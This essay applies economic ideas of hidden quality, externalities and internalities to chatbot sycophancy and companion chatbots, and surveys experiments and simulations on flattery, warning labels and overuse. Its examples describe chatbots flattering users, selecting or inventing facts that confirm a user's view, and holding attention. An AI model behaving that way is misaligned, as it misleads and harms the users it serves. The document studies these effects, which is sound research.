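# AI behaviour that users see and reward but that harms them

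## Three ways a market can reward the wrong AI behaviour

Some AI behaviour harms users even though they can see it, like it and come back for it. The main cases are sycophancy, in which a chatbot flatters its user or agrees too readily, and companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support and which a seller can design to hold their attention. Economists call harm that people bring on themselves in this way an internality. Many people are exposed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. People ask it and its competitors about money, health, work, law and their private lives.

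A market can reward a bad product for other reasons too, and those call for other remedies. An example helps to keep them apart.

A bakery owner wants to open a second shop. She asks one chatbot to summarise a forty-page lease, and the summary leaves out a clause that lets the landlord raise the rent after a year. She asks another to invent a dozen one-star customer reviews of the bakery across the road, and it does. She shows a third her business plan, which includes optimistic sales forecasts, and it replies that the plan is outstanding and that few founders think so clearly. She puts her savings into the new shop and loses them.

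She was content with the lease chatbot, the review chatbot and the flattering chatbot when she used them. A company that looked only at ratings and renewals would conclude that all three were good products.

### What the buyer cannot see

The lease chatbot has a defect that its user cannot notice. This is hidden quality, which economists classify by when, if ever, the buyer discovers it. Phillip Nelson drew up the basic classification in 1970. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) illustrates it with petrol, an ordinary good whose properties everyone knows; clothes, a search good that the buyer has to inspect before paying; and wine, an experience good that the buyer has to drink to judge. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Repairs are the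 usual example. The mechanic both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair, so a customer who drives away in a working car still does not know whether it needed the new part. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) adds the example of a taxi ride through an unfamiliar city.

A single chatbot can fall under several of these headings. Its tone is a search good, since users can judge it in a few minutes of free trial. Whether its code runs is an experience good. The completeness of a lease summary is a credence good for the baker, who asked for a summary because she could not read the lease as a lawyer would. She will go on thinking the summary was complete unless the landlord raises the rent, which would reveal the gap a year late.

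The bill can be a credence good as well. Many providers charge by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long, and count the tokens themselves. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that this leaves room to overcharge and that the incentive to do so is significant, especially because the market has many small providers with little reputation to lose. It proposes a pricing rule under which a provider gains nothing by misreporting.

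When the problem is a hidden trait, the natural remedy is to disclose it, and some experimental evidence supports this. In the experiments of *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), people chose whether to rely on AI systems of mixed quality. Partial disclosure about the systems made their work with AI substantially more efficient. The benefit shrank when bad systems were very common, and even with full disclosure, people relied on AI less than they should have.

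### Costs to others and costs to oneself

The review chatbot hides nothing from the baker, who can read the reviews and gets what she ordered. The reviews harm the owner across the road and the strangers who believe them. Harm that falls on someone other than the buyer and the seller is an externality. Giving the buyer better information does not prevent it, because she already knows what the reviews are and the harm falls on others. Economists usually propose making whoever causes the damage pay for it, through a tax or through liability in court, and for some acts a plain prohibition is simpler.

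The flattering chatbot differs from both because the baker could see its praise and was also the one who bore the loss. In *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) described such a case as a "within-person externality", or internality, in which a person ignores or underweights a consequence that their behaviour has for themselves. They listed several reasons for this: the person may be unaware of the consequence, may know of it but not know how to respond, or may discount it because it is remote or obscure.

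Their example is a diner who lives on free hamburger and free caviar. Hamburger tastes the same however often one eats it, while caviar palls. A diner who thought ahead would ration the caviar and keep it special. One who asks only which dish is nicer now will eat caviar until it is no better than hamburger, and will have lost a lasting pleasure without making a choice that looked wrong at the time. Herrnstein's name for this way of choosing is melioration. To state it exactly, the 1993 paper has the diner weigh each option by

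(its benefit now) + μ × (its effect on later benefits),

where μ measures how far the person looks ahead. At μ = 1 the person takes full account of the later effects, and at μ = 0 the person takes none. For people in between, the neglected share of the later effect is the internality.

Herrnstein and colleagues also describe a laboratory version from 1986. Seventeen people had ten minutes to press either of two keys, earning two cents a press. The wait before the next press was always two seconds shorter after key 1 than after key 2. But the wait after either key grew with the share of key 1 among the last ten presses, so key 1 always gave the shorter wait but reduced earnings over the session. Someone who always pressed it would earn 67% of what someone who never did would earn. None of the seventeen found the best strategy, and more than 40% pressed key 1 at least nine times in ten. In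 the later experiments of the 1993 paper, telling people explicitly how to earn the most only partly corrected the tendency.

Pressing keys for pennies is very different from asking a chatbot about one's marriage, and the same paper acknowledges that people often do look ahead. They avoid drugs for fear of addiction, for example, or go hungry before a good dinner. But key-pressing and evenings with a chatbot both involve many small choices spread over time, and Herrnstein and Prelec (1991) had already argued in *Melioration* that such choices can be predictably bad by the person's own preferences. The 1993 paper's other example, the workaholic, is a closer parallel. Long hours spoil life at home, which makes the office more attractive by comparison, so the person works even more. A companion chatbot could work in the same way if time with it weakened a user's friendships. Trials would be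 needed to find out whether this happens.

### True value, decision value and bias

*Regulating Internalities* (Allcott and Sunstein, 2015) puts the idea into a small model that quantifies an internality. Let p be the price of a product and v its true value, meaning its worth to the user by their own considered standard. The user should buy when v > p, but actually buys when d > p, where d is the decision value, the value that drives the choice at the moment it is made. The bias, b, is the difference between d and v, measured in money.

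Allcott and Sunstein write d = v − b. Their case study is energy efficiency, where the fear is that people buy too few thrifty cars and light bulbs, and a positive b in their notation is a bias against doing something sensible. With flattery and companionship the fear is overuse. It is easier then to turn the sign round and write

d = v + b,

so that a positive b means that people choose too much of the product. Nothing else in the model changes.

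Suppose a chatbot costs $20 a month and its charm makes every user overestimate its monthly value by $15. A user for whom it is really worth $12 thinks it is worth $27, subscribes, and loses $8 a month. A second user, for whom it is worth $40, thinks it is worth $55 and rightly subscribes. A third, for whom it is worth $2, thinks it is worth $17 and doesn't subscribe. All three have the same bias, but it harms only users whose true value lies between p − b and p, where p is the price and b is the bias. In this example, that range is $5 to $20.

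The harm therefore grows faster than the bias. If true values are evenly spread, with 1,000 people at each dollar, a bias of $2 draws in 2,000 people who should have stayed out. They lose $1 each on average, or $2,000 in total. A bias of $10 draws in 10,000 people who lose $5 each on average, or $50,000 in total. The total loss grows with the square of the bias, so a bias five times as large does twenty-five times the damage. An irritating compliment at the top of an answer may strictly be an internality but still be too small to deserve attention.

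Two adjustments make the model fit chatbots better. First, many chatbots are free, so p has to include what the user gives up besides money, above all time. Second, people rarely decide just once whether to use a chatbot. Every further hour is a new choice with its own v, d and p, so the person with a true value of $40 was right to subscribe but may still stay two hours longer each night than they would want to.

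One source of b is present bias, the pull of what is pleasant now over what one would choose in advance. Allcott and Sunstein's example is a smoker who decides to quit tomorrow and, when tomorrow comes, does not. The same thing happens to a user who means to close the app at eleven but stays on. Another source is inattention. A shopper who would choose the efficient bulb if its energy cost were shown next to the price buys the cheaper one when it isn't. Similarly, no chatbot shows users how many hours they have spent on it this month.

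False beliefs are another source of bias, and for sycophancy probably the most important. Users can be wrong about the product's effects, as when they believe that agreeable advice is impartial, or about themselves. The baker overrated her own plan, and the chatbot helped her do so. This fits the model poorly, because the model assumes that customers already have the bias b before they encounter the product. A shopper who ignores electricity bills did so before entering the shop, but flattery can create the bias that the seller then profits from.

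For that reason, some would classify the case differently. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a paper on welfare economics, groups sycophantic AI with dark patterns and other persuasive technology, and argues that a firm using such technology imposes an "autonomy externality" on each person it manipulates. It treats hidden quality separately, as a failure of verification. This view holds the firm responsible for the harm. It also covers a case that the internality model handles badly: if months of conversation change what a user wants even on reflection, then v itself has changed, and there is no fixed standard for measuring b. However, using "externality" this way no longer distinguishes victims who were party to the deal from those who were not. This matters in practice because a customer can stop using a flattering chatbot, but the owner across the road cannot opt out of the fake reviews. "Internality"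 is the more useful label as long as the user has some settled standard of their own, though a firm can still be to blame for harm that results from its customers' choices.

A more basic objection is that the model gives regulators a licence to meddle. In a reply to Allcott and Sunstein on the site of the GW Regulatory Studies Center, Brian Mannix and Susan Dudley complain that it drops the usual inference from what people choose to what they prefer, and relies instead on assumptions that "strain credulity". The danger is real, because anyone who dislikes a product can posit a b large enough to condemn it. As a safeguard, Allcott and Sunstein require evidence that a person's own choices conflict, for instance between a calm moment and an impulsive one, and a principled reason to trust one of them over the other. They also hold that if someone has gathered the relevant information and made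 an active, considered choice, a regulator should not override it merely because the regulator reads the evidence differently. These limits answer the objection in principle, but in practice a claim of internality is only as reliable as the measurement of b behind it.

### Sycophancy and companion chatbots

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the facts or the user's interest warrant. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) quotes a chatbot telling a user that their idea about software architecture was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". In the paper's logs, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages credited the user with grand significance, but the logs come from conversations that had gone badly wrong, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use.

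Earlier research on sycophancy looked mostly at agreement with explicit claims, such as a user's statement that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, widened the term to include approval of the user's actions and self-image. They point out that a chatbot can flatter a user while contradicting them. For example, when a user writes "I think I did something wrong", the chatbot might reply that they did what was right for them. The words "beyond what the facts warrant" also matter, because praise for a good plan is accurate rather than sycophantic. Calling an answer sycophantic therefore requires some view of what a fair answer would have been.

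A companion chatbot is a chatbot that people use, or that a company designs, for friendship, romance or emotional support. One example is an app in which a man talks every night to the same invented character, which remembers his day and tells him it missed him. The campaign group Public Citizen describes products that emulate close friendships and romantic relationships, mostly in text and increasingly with voices and animated faces. California's *CA SB243* defines companion chatbots by their ability to give human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs and to sustain a relationship over time. The definition used here covers use as well as design, so a general assistant becomes a companion chatbot when someone treats it as a friend.

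Both terms describe what a product does, so showing that it harms users takes separate evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a range of decisions to make, some with a chatbot's help and some without. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument favoured the user's first leaning. Yet on average the conversations moved people away from that leaning, apparently because the chatbot also raised useful considerations they had missed.

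### A test in three questions

| Question | Answer that signals a problem | Kind of failure | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the buyer see the trait? | No, or only after paying | Hidden quality | Information: disclosure, outside testing, guarantees |
| Who bears the harm? | Someone other than the buyer and the seller | Externality | Make those who cause the cost pay it, or forbid the act |
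| Would the buyer still choose it on reflection? | No, even with the trait in full view | Internality | Change the conditions of choice: commitment devices (limits that people set in advance on their own later choices), defaults, prices, limits on design |

The last question includes the words "even with the trait in full view" so that it doesn't also cover the cases in the first. On reflection the baker would reject the lease chatbot too, but only because reflection would include learning about the missing clause. She would stop using that chatbot once she was told about the clause, whereas she may have already noticed that the flattering chatbot flatters her and keep using it anyway. If she would also defend that choice after calm reflection, knowing how it harms her, then she has a taste for praise and there is no internality to correct. Asking her once isn't enough to tell a taste from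 a mistake, or to estimate b.

A case can involve more than one of these problems, and sycophancy does so more often than most, so it is worth asking every question even after one reveals a problem. Users may see a trait but not its effect. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users notice the flattery and complain that ChatGPT always opens with praise when they wish it would just answer the question. But participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues called a flattering chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as other participants did a chatbot that did not flatter. Recognising the trait may not be enough either. In the simulations of *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), a perfectly rational user who suspects the chatbot of flattery, but is unsure how much it flatters,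 can still end up believing something false. It therefore helps to ask separately whether users can see the trait and whether they can see its effect. If only the effect is hidden, the case lies on the border between hidden quality and an internality that rests on a false belief. The obvious first step is then to tell users about the effect and check whether behaviour changes.

A flattering answer can also harm both the user and someone else. In their live study, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who got the flattering version became surer that they had been in the right, and their stated willingness to apologise or make amends was about 10% lower than in the comparison group. The gap might be smaller against neutral advice, because the researchers had told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's conduct as unjustified. If the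 effect is real, the user may lose a friend, which is an internality, and the friend never gets the apology, which is an externality. The friend did not choose the chatbot and may not know that it played a part.

Behaviour that harms both the user and other people can be easier to deal with than behaviour that harms only one of them, since a single measure may reduce both harms. In *Energy Policy with Externalities and Internalities*, Allcott, Mullainathan and Taubinsky (2012) studied drivers who undervalue fuel costs when buying a car, which harms both themselves and the climate. A carbon tax designed only to protect the climate also corrects some of their mistake, and in the simulations this side benefit could more than double the tax's gain to society. But people who ignore fuel costs are also slow to respond to a fuel tax, so the best policy relies more on a subsidy for efficient cars,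 which buyers notice when they choose. Similarly, chatbot users who don't notice how many hours they spend might hardly react to a small hourly charge, so a remedy would have to change something they do notice.

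## Whether users see flattery, and whether seeing it protects them

The baker who showed a chatbot her business plan could have noticed three things: that chatbots tend to flatter, that this answer about her forecasts was flattery, and that it was making her surer of them. Research suggests that users commonly know that chatbots tend to flatter, recognise individual instances inconsistently, and rarely notice the effect on themselves.

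### Knowing that chatbots flatter

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, collected from the second half of 2025. Users of the forum have several ways to detect flattery. Some look for stock words of praise such as "Beautiful" or "Perfect". One founder gave the chatbot deliberately weak business ideas, and it endorsed them all. Others put the same question to a rival chatbot, or reword the question with the opposite slant and see the answer reverse. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions meant to make the chatbot more critical.

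The posts don't show how common such knowledge is, because the researchers found them by searching for words related to sycophancy. They also don't show whether the knowledge protects anyone. Conlon and Schwardmann provide a rough test of whether it does. The chatbot's effect on participants' choices did not differ significantly between those who named flattery as a downside of AI and those who didn't. However, the chatbot did little harm on average, so awareness could not have prevented much.

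### Spotting it in a particular answer

People are good at recognising flattery when it is aimed at someone else. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 291 people each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Readers rated the chatbot on statements such as "Showed excessive flattery". On a five-point scale, the flattering chatbots averaged 4.09 and the challenging ones 2.70. The gap was 2.32 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. In a second sample of 295 readers, the gap was 1.57. But the chatbots were designed to be extreme, and the readers had nothing at stake in the conversations.

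The scale has three parts: fawning, enthusiasm and uncritical agreement. Readers who saw more fawning trusted the chatbot less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the two samples), and those who saw more enthusiasm trusted it more (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement, the failure that cost the baker her savings, had almost no relation to trust (−0.01 and 0.02). A developer who removed only the fawning might therefore end up with a chatbot that people trust more and that agrees with them just as much.

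Users are less likely to recognise flattery when it is less blatant. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. For each of eleven requests, participants read a neutral reply and a manipulative one, and said whether either felt manipulative or deceptive. Thirty-one flagged a reply that recommended unrequested products, but only 17 flagged excessive flattery. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly showed no clear advantage. In another scenario, the chatbot praised the courage of a user who had stopped taking medication, and one participant called the reply "heart-warming".

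These participants had a neutral reply for comparison and a direct question to answer, so people chatting at home probably miss more flattery. However, Shi and colleagues counted only those who called the reply manipulative. Some of the other 17 may have noticed the praise but thought it was ordinary politeness.

Users normally see one answer from one chatbot. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came closer to that situation. They gave each participant one of four versions of the same chatbot, either to discuss policy topics such as a four-day working week (200 people) or to get feedback on emails (198 people). On a separate test of factual questions, the most sycophantic version was 8.7% accurate after a simulated user pushed back, compared with 59.6% for the default version and 81.9% for a version told to put accuracy first. Yet participants rated the most sycophantic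 version no differently from the default on respect, trust or satisfaction. With about 50 people per version in each study, a modest difference could have gone undetected. Neither task gave people many chances to catch the chatbot in a factual error, but much everyday use doesn't either.

### Noticing the effect on oneself

Dan Jurafsky, senior author on the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, says users know that models flatter them, but not that the flattery is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic" (Stanford, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, 2026).

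The interviews in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving technical problems with more and less sycophantic chatbots, fit his view. One participant noticed that one chatbot gave more warnings about mistakes while the other "just validated my ideas", but added that the prompts might have caused the difference. Participants described such differences but did not say whether their own work had suffered.

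Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether warning people about flattery protects them. They had 2,610 people each talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel. The chatbot had instructions to treat the user's conduct as justified. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner throughout the chat reading "This chatbot is AI, not human". A third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

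The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less, think it less objective and say they were less likely to use it again, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw the warnings were about as sure that they had been in the right. Their ratings were 0.08 standard deviations lower with one warning and 0.09 lower with the other, differences too small to distinguish from chance. They were also no more willing to apologise or make amends.

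The result is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. The researchers decided in advance that the smallest effect that mattered was 0.15 standard deviations. For people's certainty that they were right, the margins of error for the two warnings extend to 0.19 and 0.20, so a small but worthwhile benefit remains possible. For willingness to make amends, the stronger warning's margin ends at 0.09, which rules out a benefit large enough to matter. Because every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, the experiment also cannot show what share of the flattery's influence a warning removed.

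Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why people might trust a chatbot less and still follow it. The warnings did not change how understood, validated and cared for people felt, and those feelings may sway them. Earlier research on human flatterers found that flattery influences people even when they recognise it as insincere. People also readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them, so a general warning may not seem to apply to them.

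### A user who reasons perfectly

All these explanations blame human weakness. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues take the weakness away. Their simulated user has no vanity and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, without error. Suppose that she wants to know whether vaccines are safe, and that they are. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

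1. The user states a view, at random but in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% convinced that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it, as a news story about one child's severe allergic reaction does.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it gives whichever report best supports what she has just said, inventing one if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
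4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The number π is the chatbot's rate of sycophancy. As a rough guide to real models, the paper cites a 2025 benchmark that put this rate between 50% and 70%.

A naive user assumes every report is a true fact picked at random. A report that favours "dangerous" has a 3/5 chance of appearing if vaccines are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe, so it multiplies her odds by 1.5. If she starts out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous (odds of 1 to 1), one such report raises her to 60% (1.5 to 1) and a second to 69% (2.25 to 1). A report pointing the other way cancels one of these. After a net eleven reports for "dangerous", she is 98.9% sure, and a twelfth takes her past 99%, the paper's threshold for a "catastrophic" spiral.

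The danger comes from feedback. The surer the user is of a view, the more often she voices it, and the more often the chatbot supports it. The chatbot isn't steering her toward any particular view, so the same feedback could just as well make her certain of something true.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted how often the user became 99% sure of the falsehood at any point. This almost never happened with the baseline, a chatbot that never flatters (π = 0).

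| Chatbot | User | How often the user became sure of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| May invent facts | Naive | Above the baseline from π = 0.1, rising to half of all conversations at π = 1 |
| Reports only true facts | Naive | Less often, but still above the baseline from π = 0.1 and rising with π |
| May invent facts | Knows it may flatter | Much less often; above the baseline from π = 0.1 to 0.5, with the rate falling from 0.6 |
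| Reports only true facts | Knows it may flatter | Less often than the naive user; above the baseline from π = 0.2 |

The figure is one half at π = 1 because nothing true reliably reaches the user, so the outcome depends on which view she happens to voice first. As a check, the researchers simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of her opinion. It misled the naive user less often at every value of π above zero, so false statements alone do not explain the spirals.

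A truthful chatbot can still mislead a user by choosing which of two facts to tell her. If she says that vaccines are dangerous, a fact picked at random has a 40% chance of supporting her, but the chance that at least one of the two does is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. Choosing the fact that supports her whenever there is one therefore tends to push her away from the truth, even though everything she hears is true, whereas facts picked at random would tend to draw her towards it.

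The informed user knows that the chatbot may flatter but not how often, so she estimates π as she goes. She easily catches a chatbot that flatters constantly, because its reports follow whatever she says. She then ignores it, so it can't mislead her, but she learns nothing and stays at 50%. A chatbot that flatters moderately is more dangerous because it is sometimes informative, so she is right to give it some weight. If it also sticks to true facts, its bias is harder to detect, and it misleads her more often than one that makes things up.

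In the model, awareness removes most of the harm, although the paper's title makes it sound nearly useless. Take a user who starts at even odds and has a correct picture of the chatbot, including how likely each rate of flattery is. By Bayes' rule, she will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over those rates. This limit doesn't apply to the naive user, because her picture of the chatbot is wrong. Chandra and colleagues accept that the remaining risk can be small, but argue that small risks matter with so many users. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

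These results come from a model, with no human participants. The researchers chose the likelihoods and the length of the conversations arbitrarily, though they report that the overall pattern does not depend much on them. More importantly, two simplifications make the model overstate the harm from ordinary use. The user gets information only from the chatbot, never from a doctor, friend or newspaper. Each reply also contains a single fact, so a flattering reply never includes a counterargument. Real replies often do, which may be why Conlon and Schwardmann's sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their first leaning.

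The simulation is too optimistic about people, who don't recalculate their odds after each message. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, warned participants distrusted the chatbot more but barely discounted its advice. The simulation paper also mentions two men who came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but kept spiralling. Eugene Torres, an accountant, believed he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Two cases are little evidence of how often this happens, but they show that suspicion can fail to protect people in practice as well as in a simulation.

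### One-sided examples, tested on people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied the choice of evidence with human participants. They too start from Bayesian reasoning. If a chatbot draws its examples from the user's own guess, the user treats those examples as independent evidence even though the guess produced them. They prove that a population of such users gets no closer to the truth on average, while each user is likely to grow more certain of their initial guess.

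One experiment tested this with a version of a classic puzzle from 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them another example that fit the true rule. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might see 8-10-12, which also fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which refutes it.

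Batista and Griffiths divided 557 people among five versions of the chatbot. When the chatbot drew its examples from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, and confidence fell by 57 points on average. With the default chatbot, which had no special instructions about examples, 5.9% found the rule and confidence rose by 5 points. Results were similar with a chatbot instructed to confirm each guess, where 8.4% found the rule and confidence rose by about 10 points. With a chatbot designed to contradict each guess, 14.1% found the rule and confidence fell by 21 points. The fifth version was instructed to praise participants and make them feel intelligent, but had no instructions about which examples to give, and 11.8% of its users found the rule.

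The fivefold gap in success between random and default examples is solid, but the gap between confirming and contradicting examples was within the range of chance. More people also dropped out of the random group (16% gave no final confidence rating, against 2% in the confirming group), and if those who left were the ones struggling, the group's success rate is inflated. The task took about five minutes, and participants had nothing at stake. Whether the default chatbot was sycophantic is also debatable. The paper acknowledges that a language model may offer 8-10-12 because it treats a stated guess as a request for confirmation, or because such an example continues the pattern, though the effect on the participant is the same either way.

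Nobody warned these participants, so the experiment does not test whether awareness would have protected them. They could notice praise and ignore it, but they could not see the sequences the chatbot had left out. The openly flattering version did no worse than the default, so a chatbot's tone may be a poor guide to whether its examples are one-sided.

### How far disclosure can help

Sycophancy therefore has a visible part, the praise and tone, and a hidden part, the choice of facts. The choice of facts is hidden quality, like the missing clause in the baker's lease summary, because every fact in an answer may be correct and the user still doesn't know which facts the chatbot left out. One of the Reddit users had learned to skip the compliments and go straight to the content, but that removes only the visible part.

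A general warning mostly tells people that the chatbot flatters users, which many of them already know. Its clearest benefit so far is that people say they are slightly less likely to use the chatbot again. In the first section's model, the warning may lower the decision value d and so keep some people from using the chatbot when they shouldn't. It has not yet been shown to protect them once they are talking to the chatbot. A notice saying only that the chatbot is an AI, which some disclosure laws require, did not measurably reduce even people's stated likelihood of returning.

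More specific information should protect users better. The informed user in the simulations struggles because she doesn't know π, the rate of flattery. If she knew it exactly, the ceiling of one conversation in 99 would hold for each chatbot, not just on average. Outside testers could estimate something like π by asking a chatbot the same question with opposite leanings and publishing how far the answers move, as some Reddit users already do by hand. Tone is easier to measure. When Rehani and colleagues had three language models rate 838 conversations, all three separated the flattering chatbots from the challenging ones more sharply than human readers had. But a rating based on the transcript alone would miss an omitted fact, so testers would still need to compare answers. A published rate would also help only those users who adjust for it, and the warning experiment gives little reason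 to expect that most would.

Telling people that a chatbot is flattering them will make the least difference to those who already see the flattery and want it. In the Reddit discussions, positive feeling about sycophancy was nearly as common as serious concern (roughly 10% and 9% of the discussion, by a crude word count), and some users said the chatbot's validation supported them through trauma or isolation. A minority of the people Shi and colleagues interviewed recognised a reply as manipulative but still accepted or even preferred it, because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. These people may be making a mistake or may simply like being flattered.

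## How to tell a harmful choice from a taste, and measure the gap

Some of the Reddit users who noticed ChatGPT's flattery liked it and wanted to keep it. An observer's distaste for flattery is not evidence that these users are worse off. To keep the observer's taste out of the judgment, Allcott and Sunstein propose looking for conflicts among a person's own choices. Applying this safeguard requires knowing which of the conflicting choices to trust.

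### Which choices to trust

Allcott and Sunstein list four conditions under which a choice is good evidence of what someone wants:

- It is well informed.
- It is considered, meaning that the person weighed every relevant feature of the product.
- It is active, meaning that the person picked an option and did not just leave a default in place.
- If the person is prone to present bias, it is a long-run choice, made in advance and not on impulse.

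A user's choice to keep chatting at one in the morning because the app has begun another story fails at least two of these conditions. If the same user decides on a Sunday afternoon how many evenings to give the app next month, while looking at last month's hours of use, that choice meets all four. The Sunday choice should therefore count if the two conflict.

The conditions concern only how people choose. For example, a widower who talks to a companion chatbot every evening might read the research on whether such chatbots deepen loneliness, find it unconvincing and renew his subscription for a year. A regulator who finds the same research convincing can try to change his mind, but can't call his choice an internality under these conditions.

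Allcott and Sunstein's own case study shows why it matters to start from people's choices. In 2012 US regulators estimated that new fuel economy standards would bring $475 billion in net private benefits. Gains that large make sense only if something, such as inattention to fuel costs, keeps buyers from choosing efficient cars without the standards. Economists then studied how petrol prices affect the relative prices of efficient and inefficient used cars. One study found that buyers took account of 76% of future fuel costs, and two others found close to 100%. The engineering model may have overstated the savings, or the market may have had some other flaw, but buyers' behaviour showed a moderate bias at most. An expert's calculation of how much chatbot use is good for people could go wrong in the same way.

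### *Digital Addiction*, the model study

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured how far people's phone use exceeds what they would choose in advance. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads in spring 2020 and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on six tempting uses: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these.

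The researchers assigned two treatments at random and independently of each other. A quarter of participants got a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They learned of it three weeks before it began. 60% of participants got a limit function that let them set a daily maximum for any app. Changes took effect the next day, so nobody could raise a limit on impulse. Some could postpone a limit once they reached it, in most cases after a delay. Setting a limit was optional and unpaid.

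The bonus cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the next three. This suggests that use is a habit, since using the apps less now makes people want them less later. Participants predicted this lasting drop accurately when asked, yet they hardly cut down in the weeks before the bonus began, when doing so would have made the money easier to earn. The researchers estimate that people gave only about 10% of the proper weight to the effect of today's use on tomorrow's, which is roughly a μ of 0.1 in Herrnstein's terms.

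The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. In the last three weeks, 78% of the group still had limits low enough to restrict their use. When the researchers offered them cash to give up the limit function for three weeks, they valued it at $4.20 on average. A person with no self-control problem has no reason to pay for a restriction on themselves, so these people apparently expected to use the apps more than they wanted to.

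The estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use comes from combining the two treatments:

1. **Response to price.** A price of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 0.93 hours. If demand is a straight line, cutting use by a full hour a day would take a price of $2.50 ÷ 0.93, or about $2.68 an hour.
2. **Temptation.** In their first three weeks the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day, or 0.405 hours. A price of $2.68 × 0.405, or about $1.09 an hour, would have done the same. This is b for an hour of use.
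3. **Habit.** An extra minute a day in one three-week period leads directly to 0.34 extra minutes a day in the next, 0.10 in the one after and less later, or about half a minute in all. Those added minutes have follow-on effects of their own (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), which roughly double the 24 minutes to 48.
4. **Share.** 48 minutes out of 153 is 31%.

Half of the 31% therefore depends on the habit calculation, and the evidence for that half is weaker. If that calculation were right, the effect of the limits should have grown as old habits faded, but it shrank slightly. The researchers note this mismatch and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to keep to the limits. The other half, about 16% of use, is close to the drop in use that the limits directly caused.

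The calculation also assumes that limits remove all temptation and do nothing else. Allcott and colleagues call this conservative, because b would be larger if the limits removed only part of the temptation. Their alternative methods put b between about $1 and $3 an hour. But b is too high if the limits also blocked use that people would have endorsed. People also spent roughly half of the time saved by the limits on other phone apps.

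The loss per person is small. Some of the excess minutes are worth almost as much as the user thinks and some are worth $1.09 an hour less, so the average loss is half of $1.09 an hour. For 0.405 excess hours a day, that is 22 cents. Over three weeks the loss is about $4.62, close to the $4.20 that participants would give up to keep the limits.

*Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), scales this up to $20.3 billion a year for all American social media users. It compares this with estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year, beyond what they pay. People can overuse a product and still be much better off with it than without it. Overuse also varies from person to person, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

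The brief's distinction between engaging and addictive features would be useful for companion chatbots. Either kind can add an hour of use, but people choosing in advance would want to keep the engaging feature and its extra hour, and would rather not have the addictive one. A rise in minutes of use therefore can't show whether a chatbot's voice or memory is good for its users. To find out, one would have to ask users in advance whether they want the feature next month.

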